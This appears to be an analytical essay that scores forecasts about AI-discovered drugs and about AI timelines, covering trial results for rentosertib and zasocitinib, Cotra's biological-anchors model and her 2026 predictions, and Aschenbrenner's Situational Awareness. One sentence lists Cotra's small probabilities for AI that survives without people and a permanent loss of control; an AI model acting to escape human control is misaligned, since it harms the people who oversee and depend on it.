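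The FDA's figure for Phase III looks too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a historical rate of about 58% in its background notes, and Paul and colleagues estimated 70%. The FDA's percentage may once have meant the share of all drugs entering trials, rather than of those reaching Phase III. At 58%, about 13% of drugs would reach review instead of 6%. The percentage gains from improving Phase I or Phase II would not change, because the Phase III rate multiplies every row equally.

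Phase II is also the most important test of AI, because a company with excellent chemistry software but a mistaken theory of the disease would do well in Phase I, which mostly tests whether the molecule is safe, and fail in Phase II.

### The 2024 count

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group published the first systematic count of AI-discovered drugs in trials. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. Of the 24 with Phase I results, 21 had succeeded, or about 87%. Of the ten with Phase II results, four had succeeded, or 40%. Murphy and colleagues give historical success rates of about 40% to 65% for Phase I and about 40% for Phase II.

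If the true Phase I success rate were 70%, at least 21 of 24 drugs would succeed only about 4% of the time, so these drugs probably did do better than usual. We can learn almost nothing from the Phase II result, because exactly four successes out of ten would happen 23% of the time if the true rate were 33%, and 21% of the time if it were 50%.

It is also unclear whether AI explains the Phase I result. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair comparison would use drugs discovered without AI and aimed at similar targets. However, about half of the studies in the count were of cancer drugs, which fail more often than most. The same review gives an estimate that a cancer drug has less than a 5% chance of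 passing all three phases. An average Phase II success rate for a group with so many cancer drugs may therefore be slightly better than it looks.

Later reviews still rely on this count. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that AI-assisted compounds still move through trials at about the same rate as others. Jayatunga's team was more hopeful and, according to Jayanth's *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, thought AI could also improve results in Phases II and III because many companies were investing in better ways to choose targets.

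### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the best test so far of whether AI can choose a drug target. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico's software proposed blocking a protein called TNIK, which one of the lead investigators says nobody had linked to fibrosis before, and then generated a molecule that blocks it. This took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Paul and colleagues estimate 4.5 years for the same stages. The drug then passed a Phase I trial in 78 healthy people.

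The Phase IIa trial, a small early version of Phase II, took place in China with 71 patients. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers randomly assigned the patients to four groups of about equal size, which took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day, or a placebo. Everyone stayed on their usual medicines, and treatment lasted up to 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and the rare side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

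The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 60 mg group and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Existing drugs only slow the loss of lung capacity, so a real gain would be remarkable.

But each group had only about 18 people. AJMC, a managed-care journal, gave the 95% confidence interval for the placebo group as a loss of 116.1 millilitres to a gain of 75.6. If the results in the 60 mg group varied as much, the interval for the difference between the groups would run from about −17 to 254 millilitres, which includes zero. The 60 mg group was also one of three that received the drug, and the best of three groups will often look good by chance. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, though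 patients in the 60 mg group reported less trouble with coughing.

The Phase III trial should settle the question. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and about 320 people at 47 Chinese centres will take either the drug or a placebo for a year. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, and a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well.

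Approval would then come in about 2030. Insilico chose its candidate molecule in early 2021, so the stages after discovery would have taken about nine years, the same as Paul and colleagues' estimate for an ordinary drug. The whole project would have taken about 11 years instead of 13.5, with all of the time saved in the discovery stages.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is much closer to the market. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese drug company Takeda bought it in a deal worth about $6 billion. The drug blocks TYK2, a protein involved in the immune attack that causes psoriasis.

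In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. AJMC (2026) reported that skin cleared completely in about 25% to 33% of patients on the drug. According to Takeda, 62.1% of patients on zasocitinib had an adverse event in the first 16 weeks and 3.0% had a serious one, compared with 46.9% and under 1% on the placebo.

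In June 2026 zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, Bristol Myers Squibb's TYK2 pill, in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The FDA is giving the application a faster priority review and is due to decide in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

These results show that Nimbus designed an excellent molecule. They are weak evidence about whether AI can choose targets, because the FDA had already approved Sotyktu, which acts on the same target, in 2022. They are also weak evidence about whether AI speeds up drug development. BioPharma Dive reported that Nimbus had been working on a TYK2 drug for a decade by late 2022. Approval in 2027 would therefore come more than 14 years after the work began, compared with about 13.5 years for an ordinary drug.

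### The failures

Several other drugs have failed or stalled:

- **DSP-1181**, which Exscientia and Sumitomo designed for obsessive-compulsive disorder, ended after Phase I despite a good safety record.
- **Ulotaront**, a schizophrenia drug that Sunovion found with the help of machine learning, failed two Phase III trials in 2023. Patients on the placebo improved unusually much, which made any benefit harder to detect.
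- **BenevolentAI's eczema drug** failed a Phase IIa trial in 2023, and the company later cut its staff.
- **Exscientia's A2A programme**, a cancer treatment, stopped after a competitor's data suggested that such drugs had little effect, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.
- **REC-994**, Recursion's drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's shares then fell by a double-digit percentage.
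- **VRG50635**, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, did not get beyond an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026) reported in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

About two thirds of ordinary drugs that enter Phase II also fail there, so this list doesn't show that AI makes drugs worse. Most of the drugs on the list disappointed because they did too little for patients, which chemistry software cannot fix. Verge's failure is the most relevant to the larger forecasts, because Verge had used AI to choose the drug's target.

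### What counts as "AI-discovered"

There is no agreed threshold for calling a drug AI-discovered. AI can suggest a target, design a molecule or predict how the molecule will behave, and a company may use it for one or all of these steps. Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, called the phrase "discovered by AI" itself debatable, according to Scientific Computing World.

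Zasocitinib is the hardest drug to classify as discovered with AI or not. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using both machine learning and physics-based simulation, which calculates how strongly a molecule should bind from the forces between atoms. Drug companies used such simulations long before the current AI boom. World Pharma Today nevertheless reported that Nimbus had identified the compound "with the help of AI", and a headline in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* went further. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's president of research and development, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound from 2020.

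Jayatunga's count used a much broader definition, which included old drugs that AI had matched to a new disease. By that definition, the first approval came in May 2022, when the FDA approved baricitinib, an arthritis pill, for some patients hospitalized with COVID-19. BenevolentAI's researchers had used AI in February 2020 to suggest that it might help people with the disease. Most lists of AI-discovered drugs leave baricitinib out because it was not a new drug.

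The date of the first approval therefore depends on the rule:

| Rule for calling a drug AI-discovered | First approval |
|---|---|
| AI found a new use for an existing drug | May 2022 (baricitinib) |
| Machine learning helped to design a new molecule | Probably March 2027 (zasocitinib) |
| AI proposed both the target and the molecule | About 2030 (rentosertib, if it works) |
| The discovery needed AI from after 2022 | Probably the early 2030s |

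Murphy and colleagues cite an analysis of 6,151 phase transitions, in which drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from Phase I to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered trials at the start of 2023 would be approved in mid-2033, though an urgent or very effective drug could be faster.

Rentosertib's Phase III trial is entirely in China, so a first approval there might not count towards a forecast about FDA approval.

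### The forecasts so far

Most public predictions about AI drugs have been too vague to score. In December 2023, MedCity News noted that AI-discovered drugs had disappointed in trials for eczema, schizophrenia and cancer, and warned that the wait in drug research "could be a little longer". In September 2025, Fortune quoted an analyst who thought the next 12 months of data would be critical for AI drug companies. During those months, zasocitinib succeeded in Phase III and rentosertib entered it, but the FDA still had not approved an AI-discovered drug, so both optimists and sceptics could claim that the results supported them.

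Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising* reports a survey of people in the drug industry. Only 15% of respondents thought AI was already doing transformative work in research and development, but three quarters expected it to transform drug discovery by 2030. That prediction is hard to check because nobody defined "transform". A chemist could reasonably say that finding a candidate molecule in 18 months meets the test, while a doctor could say that nothing has changed until patients get better drugs.

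The most specific press forecast, in *Takeda’s TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown* (Taylor, June 2026), is that zasocitinib will launch in 2027. This will be easy to check, but it covers only one drug, which had already passed its trials.

Murphy and colleagues asked a better question of their panel, a regular survey of several hundred AI experts. They wanted to know what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. Here "recently" means approved in the year in question or the year before. Each expert gave a central estimate, and these were the results:

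| Year | Bottom quartile of experts | Median expert | Top quartile of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.5% or less | 1.6% | 4.1% or more |
| 2030 | 2.2% or less | 5% | 10% or more |
| 2040 | 10% or less | 25% | 50% or more |

Superforecasters, people who forecast accurately in past tournaments, gave a median of 45% for 2040, while public participants gave 15%. This was one of the few questions on which superforecasters expected noticeably more from AI than the experts did.

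The question counts only drugs that companies developed through significant use of AI, in processes that probably would not have happened without AI abilities from after 2022. Zasocitinib dates from 2020 and rentosertib from early 2021, so neither should count. Trials take 10.5 years on average, so the right answer is probably zero for 2027 and may be close to zero for 2030.

How the organisers will apply the definition is less certain. Their staff will look for a significant use of AI in each company's account of how it found its drug, and if they cannot decide, at least five outside experts will vote. If zasocitinib is counted, it would be one of about 100 drugs approved in 2026 and 2027. With average sales, it would make up about 1% of their combined sales, which is close to the median forecast. The median forecast could therefore be nearly right or wrong depending on whether zasocitinib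 is counted.

The panellists also disagreed about the definition. Those with high forecasts mostly read it broadly, while one with a low forecast asked whether older statistical methods such as random forests counted as AI. Another panellist wrote in 2025 that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have started Phase III, which was true at the time according to a footnote in the paper. This is true only if zasocitinib, which had been in Phase III since 2023, does not count as an AI-discovered drug.

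The forecasts for 2040 also reflect different views of AI. One panellist expected superintelligence to have automated drug discovery almost completely by then. Others thought a single blockbuster could dominate sales, or that nearly every company would be using AI by 2040. One panellist with a low forecast reasoned that because 9% of drugs entering trials were AI-discovered and trials take ten years, slightly more than 9% of new drugs would be AI-discovered a decade later.

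The panellist seems to have misread the background notes. The notes cite a 2022 study that found about 160 AI drug programmes, 15 of which had reached trials. The 9% is the share of those programmes that had entered trials, so it doesn't show what share of all drugs in trials came from AI.

The method behind that forecast is still good. Drugs that count for 2040 must win approval in 2039 or 2040, so at the average pace they will enter trials between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Unless trials become much faster, the top quartile can be right only if AI-discovered drugs account for about half the eventual sales of the drugs that enter Phase I around 2029. We can therefore check the 2040 forecast about ten years early.

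### What trials can show by the end of 2028

Amodei's forecast depends on discoveries coming ten times as fast. New approvals will provide almost no evidence of this by the end of 2028, because at the average pace a drug approved in 2028 would have entered trials in 2018. The approval of zasocitinib would also be weak evidence, despite the many headlines it would produce about the first AI drug, because people on both sides already expect it. If a believer in rapid progress gave it a 95% chance and a doubter 90%, approval would multiply the odds that the believer is right by only 1.06.

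Phase II results will be more useful. If 20 more AI-discovered drugs have results by the end of 2028 and ten succeed, that outcome would be about 3.4 times as likely under a true success rate of 50% as under a rate of 33%. If 25 out of 50 succeed, it would be about 22 times as likely. Twenty results seem possible, since Jayatunga's team found 67 molecules still in trials at the end of 2023.

But better success rates alone are unlikely to produce a tenfold increase in new drugs. At the FDA's rates, about 64 of every 1,000 drugs reach review. To get 640 from the same 1,000, each of the three phases would have to pass about 86% of its drugs. Otherwise companies would need to start many more trials and recruit many more patients.

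Patients for trials are already hard to find. Generate Biomedicines is testing GB-0895, an asthma antibody that it says it optimised with AI, in two Phase III trials of 786 people each. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, and the company expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028. Rentosertib's trial will take about three years, although each patient takes the drug for only one year. Faster recruitment could shorten trials a lot without any change in biology, which supports Amodei's view that some of the delay is avoidable. But ten times as many trials would compete for the same patients, and a year of treatment alone would use up all the time he allows for a trial.

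Neither of these Phase III trials will do much to test the tenfold claim by the end of 2028. Results for GB-0895 should arrive in late 2028 or early 2029, but the drug acts on a protein that an approved asthma drug already targets, so success would mostly be evidence of good antibody design. Rentosertib's results would be more informative about AI's ability to choose targets, but they are not due until October 2029.

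If AI made drug discovery ten times faster, the first sign should be a sharp rise in the number of new drugs entering Phase I. Paul and colleagues estimate that design takes 4.5 years. If AI cut that to a tenth, and safety tests in animals and cells still took a year, a project begun in January 2027 would reach its first human trial in about June 2028, instead of mid-2032 at the ordinary pace. Dozens of drugs from projects begun in 2027 or later reaching Phase I by the end of 2028 would be strong evidence that discovery had sped up, because at the ordinary pace there should be almost none.

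## Ajeya Cotra's forecasts from computing power, 2020 to 2026

The forecasts about curing disease depend on when much more capable AI arrives. The best-known early attempt to calculate that date was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report she wrote at Open Philanthropy. Cotra used brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power it takes to produce intelligence, then worked out when somebody could afford that much. The report makes no forecast about biology. Amodei was one of two advisers whose discussions with Cotra led to the report, but she warned readers not to treat it as his view.

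Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that would raise the economy's growth from 3% a year to roughly 30%.

### The 2020 calculation

Cotra measured computing power in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Nobody knows how many it takes to train transformative AI, so she made several guesses, each tied to something in nature:

- **A lifetime.** A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that makes 10²⁴. Machines learn less efficiently than children, so Cotra put the median a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. She then raised it to 10²⁸, because companies could already have afforded some of the smaller training runs in this anchor's range, and she thought one of them would have built transformative AI by then if so little computing were enough.
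- **A brain-sized neural network.** This would be about ten times as powerful as a brain, and developers would train it in the way they already trained smaller networks. The cost depends on how long each training example has to be, so Cotra split this anchor into three, with typical examples lasting about 30 seconds, nine hours and a year.
- **The genome.** This version has year-long examples but far fewer of them, because it assumes that the network has only as many adjustable settings as the human genome has bytes (750 million).
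- **Evolution.** Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with about the brainpower of a nematode worm (10⁴ operations a second). Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that makes 10⁴¹.

For the neural networks, the computing needed for training is the computing for each second of experience, times the seconds in each example, times the number of examples. Cotra used earlier AI models to estimate the number of examples as 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of adjustable settings. She tried this on a small problem, training an AI to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. With 10¹¹ operations a second, hour-long examples and three billion settings, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, that would cost $200 million, which she thought explained why nobody had done it.

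She then gave each anchor a weight, and assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three and a half years, up to a limit. The last column below applies those rates for 30 years:

| Anchor | Weight | Median operations needed in 2020 | Median needed in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ |
| Neural network, 30-second examples | 20% | 10³¹ | 10²⁹ |
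| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Neural network, nine-hour examples | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Neural network, year-long examples | 15% | 10³⁸ | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| None of these is enough | 10% | | Not this century |

The probability for 2050 depends on how much computing someone could buy that year. Cotra expected the number of operations per dollar to double every 2.5 years, which would raise it from 10¹⁷ to about 4 × 10²⁰ after twelve doublings. If the richest developer spent $500 billion on one training run, about 1% of a US economy that had grown by 3% a year, that would buy 2 × 10³² operations. This is more than the median for four of the anchors, whose weights add up to 65%.

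Cotra's full model gave about 46% for 2050, according to Rose Hadshar, who analysed it with the Forecasting Research Institute. The difference comes mostly from treating each anchor as a single number, whereas Cotra used a wide range of values. The median for nine-hour examples is only about seven times below the budget, so not much more than half of that anchor's 30% should count. Repeating the calculation for every year gives a curve, which Cotra summarised in her own case as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050.

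### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. Her new probabilities were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her probability for 2036 had been 15%, so the change multiplied the odds by about three. As she pointed out, this implies that everything she had learned and worked out in two years was three times as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2036 as if it was not.

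The most important reason was that she now thought less capable AI would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, including science. By 2022 she thought AI only had to automate most of the work of AI research, because it could then help build more capable AI. If researchers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI assistants that made them ten times as fast would cut that to one year.

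This also reduced the computing power needed for training. Cotra had thought transformative AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which might require very long training examples. An AI that only wrote code and ran experiments could manage without that ability and learn from short examples.

She also corrected her price for computing, because large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used. With two other corrections, this meant that her 2020 figure for affordable effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in algorithms) should have been nearly ten times higher. The change matters less because she expected that amount to grow tenfold in less than two years.

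However, Cotra was surprised that companies had not sold more products based on language models, which she took as a small sign that the models were less useful than she had thought. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later. She also suspected that she was updating too slowly because a large change would make her earlier views look unreasonable.

### The objections to the method

Critics called the anchors arbitrary. They run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, a factor of ten trillion. Cotra used the word "arbitrarily" about some of her own choices and said the weights rested on intuitions that differ from person to person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant.

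Cotra's defence of the upper end is persuasive. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ operations to train, fewer than evolution used in a single second. If AI were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals. She therefore thought it 90% likely that evolution's total would be enough. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, her former colleague Holden Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date.

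The weights also mattered little. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, found that using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network trained on examples lasting hours to days, barely changes the result, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out.

Another complaint was that the range of answers was too wide to be useful. Cotra published a conservative and an aggressive version of her forecast alongside her best guess. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares them:

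| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

A government that would prepare for a 45% chance might ignore a 2% one. Cotra wrote in 2022 that her most robust lesson was that AI might radically upend the world soon enough to matter for ordinary planning. Even her best guess supports that, since few governments would ignore an 18% chance of such a change within 16 years.

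Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought instead that the model was overconfident, because Cotra had used single values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve, without allowing for error in them. He was right, since the 2020 model, despite its wide range, gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

### The input that was wrong

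The strongest evidence against Cotra's forecasts is that algorithms improved much faster than she expected. Astral Codex Ten drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her inputs with what had happened since 2020. She had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast prices would fall. But she had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became 3 times as efficient. This error accounts for about three quarters of the gap.

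Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition, which showed that the computing needed to match a famous 2012 program had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve a program faster when they have a simple test to aim at, as they did in image recognition. Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have been far too low, because the study's pace was only about 1.7-fold a year. Researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where most of the savings have already been found.

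Cotra had warned readers about this in the report. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main input. She also said there was "massive room for judgment" in her adjustment and that many readers would want to change it. Most people who cited the report repeated the median without her warning.

GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. The anchor with the most weight needs 3 × 10³⁴, which is 10¹¹ times as many. At 3.6-fold growth a year, training would reach that number in about 20 years, in 2040. (Cotra's median was later still, partly because she expected growth to slow.) At 10.7-fold growth a year, it would take under 11 years, until 2031, so the error adds about nine years. Crox got a similar date, 2030, by putting the measured figures into a successor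 to Cotra's model.

The anchors could still be wrong, so this doesn't show that transformative AI will arrive in 2030, but they are becoming testable. If effective compute has kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs of late 2026 use the equivalent of about 5 × 10²⁹ operations at 2020 efficiency. On that assumption, they have passed the lifetime anchor's median without making the economy grow at 30% a year, which is evidence against that anchor. They would reach the median for 30-second examples in about 2028.

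### The predictions for 2026

Cotra also makes forecasts for the year ahead, which are much easier to check. In December 2024 she answered a survey about what would happen in 2025. In January 2026 she reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. But she underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting that annualized December revenue would reach about $17 billion when it reached $30.5 billion. Part of that error may have come from a starting figure that was too low.

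In the same post she made new predictions for the end of 2026, including one about time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she guessed 24 because progress might have sped up.

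Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) explains why she had given up on that forecast by March 5. METR, where Cotra now works, had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the previous record. Even if progress then returned to the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the record would pass 30 hours by the end of December. She raised her guess to over 100 hours.

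The March estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. If the true figure was at the bottom of that interval, growth at the old pace would bring it to only about 14 hours by December. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, which suggested a higher figure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) also tentatively put the time horizon at a month or more for software tasks whose results are easy to check. Cotra doubted that METR could build new tasks fast enough to measure the true figure by the end of the year, so her original forecast may never be graded precisely.

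She had also listed ten tasks in pairs. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. In August she graded them early in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol:

| | Easier task (80%) | Grade in August | Harder task (20%) | Grade in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
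| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at a complex new game | Not met |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film fit for a festival | Not met |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make a very good game | Not met |
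| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or computer science journal could publish | Met "in spirit" |

In June, Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, without software built specially for it. This result is relevant to Cotra's 2020 question about learning new games.

The prediction about a mathematics paper was the hardest to grade. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions over the summer, but when Cotra posted that her prediction had been beaten, several people replied that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper itself. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she counted the prediction as beaten in spirit. The mathematical part became even clearer with later results, including AI-written proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI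 of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the 1970s. Scott Aaronson described these proofs in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026).

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the ten tasks support this only weakly. She expected about five to happen by December 31, or about three by August 13 if they arrived evenly. Four had happened by August 13, counting the paper. That is a third faster, but one extra success could easily be luck. Her Brier score will be 0.22 if nothing else on the list happens by the end of December, and 0.10 if the party and the short film also happen. A forecaster whose 80% and 20% probabilities were exactly right would expect 0.16, so either score would be reasonable.

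Two of her other forecasts look too low. Her forecast for a combined index of benchmarks corresponds to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier. She also expected the three companies' combined revenue to reach a rate of $110 billion a year in December. Fortune reported in "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026) that Anthropic alone had taken in $17 billion in three months, a rate of $68 billion a year. Even if Anthropic had not grown since, the other two would need a combined rate of only $42 billion a year to reach her forecast.

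She gave low odds to the most extreme events. She put a 10% chance on AI research becoming almost fully automated in 2026, which she defined as the leading company being able to fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She gave 5% to AI that beats the best human expert in every field, 2.5% to AI that could survive and grow without people, and 0.5% to a permanent loss of control. None had happened by early December. In October, most code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person's help, which suggests that almost full automation was not close there. These outcomes fit her forecasts but are weak evidence on whether 10% was a better estimate than 2% or 20%.

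### A worried forecaster who was often too slow

Cotra has spent years working on the risks of fast AI progress. In February 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and runs a podcast, that there was a pretty good chance the world of 2050 would differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherer era. Her largest errors were forecasts that proved too slow, on algorithms in 2020, revenue in 2025, and software and mathematics in 2026, though a sceptic might expect someone with her views to exaggerate how fast AI will improve. She did expect too much progress on benchmarks in 2025. She also gave AI a 20% chance of planning a wedding, which she thought unlikely and which nobody has seen it come close to doing.

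Hadshar put forecasts that superforecasters had made in 2022 into Cotra's model, which then gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. That puts the median after 2070, much later than Cotra's. The superforecasters worried less about AI than Cotra did, but they did not forecast the inputs better. Some of their forecasts were already out of date by 2023, even though they had made them two years after Cotra made hers.

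Nobody can judge yet whether Cotra's 2040 median is too late, because transformative AI has not arrived. But her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was too low, even though she took fast progress seriously and adjusted the trend upwards to allow for it. Several people whose views she respected told her the January predictions were probably too bullish when she published them.

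## Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Cotra had estimated how much computing transformative AI would need and then when somebody could afford it. Aschenbrenner instead measured the progress from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to GPT-4 in 2023, and projected that the same amount would happen again by the end of 2027. He called AGI by then "strikingly plausible".

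### Counting orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner counts OOMs from three sources:

- **Computing power.** The computing used to train leading models had grown by about half an OOM a year for some fifteen years, mostly because companies spent more.
- **Algorithms.** If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computing, that counts as one OOM. In image recognition, methods improved by about half an OOM a year from 2012 to 2021. The research group Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods.
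- **"Unhobbling".** This is his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it reason step by step or use tools.

The first two make up effective compute, which therefore grows about tenfold a year. That is close to the 10.7-fold growth that Crox later measured when he checked Cotra's inputs. Aschenbrenner's totals are as follows:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
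|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Four years at one OOM a year gives 4 OOMs, or 10,000-fold growth, but his best guess is 5, or 100,000-fold. Most of the gap arises because the end of 2027 is almost five years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. He also thought somebody might build a $100 billion computing cluster by then, which would put growth in computing power at the top of his range. A company that had needed three months to train GPT-4 could repeat the job in about a minute with 5 OOMs, or about 13 minutes with 4.

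Aschenbrenner gave no number for unhobbling, but he thought its gains were roughly as large as those from the other two sources. As evidence, he cited METR's tests of AI agents. GPT-4's score on these tests rose from 5% to nearly 40% with the same underlying model, through tools, supporting software and better training after the main run.

He expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (pieces of words), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Several months of thought would take millions of tokens, or about 4 OOMs more. A study of the board game Hex found that using 1.2 OOMs more computing during play could replace 1 OOM of training computing. At that rate, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would replace a little over 3 OOMs of training. Three months after the essay, OpenAI released its first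 model trained to reason at length.

### From more computing to a researcher's job

The sum is an amount of effective compute. To link this to AGI, Aschenbrenner compares models with schoolchildren. He describes GPT-2 as roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 as a smart high-schooler. He argues that another jump of the same size would probably produce a model that can outperform people with PhDs, and that unhobbling would turn that model into a colleague that could do an AI researcher's job.

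This step doesn't follow from the arithmetic, which estimates how much more progress to expect but not how much AGI requires. School years are also a poor measure of AI because a model's abilities are uneven. GPT-4 beat most high-schoolers on exams but, unlike many of them, could not work alone on a project for a week. Aschenbrenner himself called the comparison "highly imperfect". In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

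Aschenbrenner's evidence for the step is that test scores rise predictably with effective compute. He expected models to master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two. They did, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they reached 94.3% by May 2026. But a researcher's job requires more than answering questions, and unhobbling has to provide most of the rest, so the forecast depends most on the source of progress that he could not measure.

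His definition of AGI also varies. He defines it as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, but also writes that it could automate basically every job that people can do remotely. An AI could meet the first definition without meeting the second.

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the main risk to the trend was that companies were running out of text to train on. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web contained about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. He thought there was "a very real chance things stall out", but guessed that companies would find ways for models to learn more from less data, as a student learns more from working through a textbook than from skimming it.

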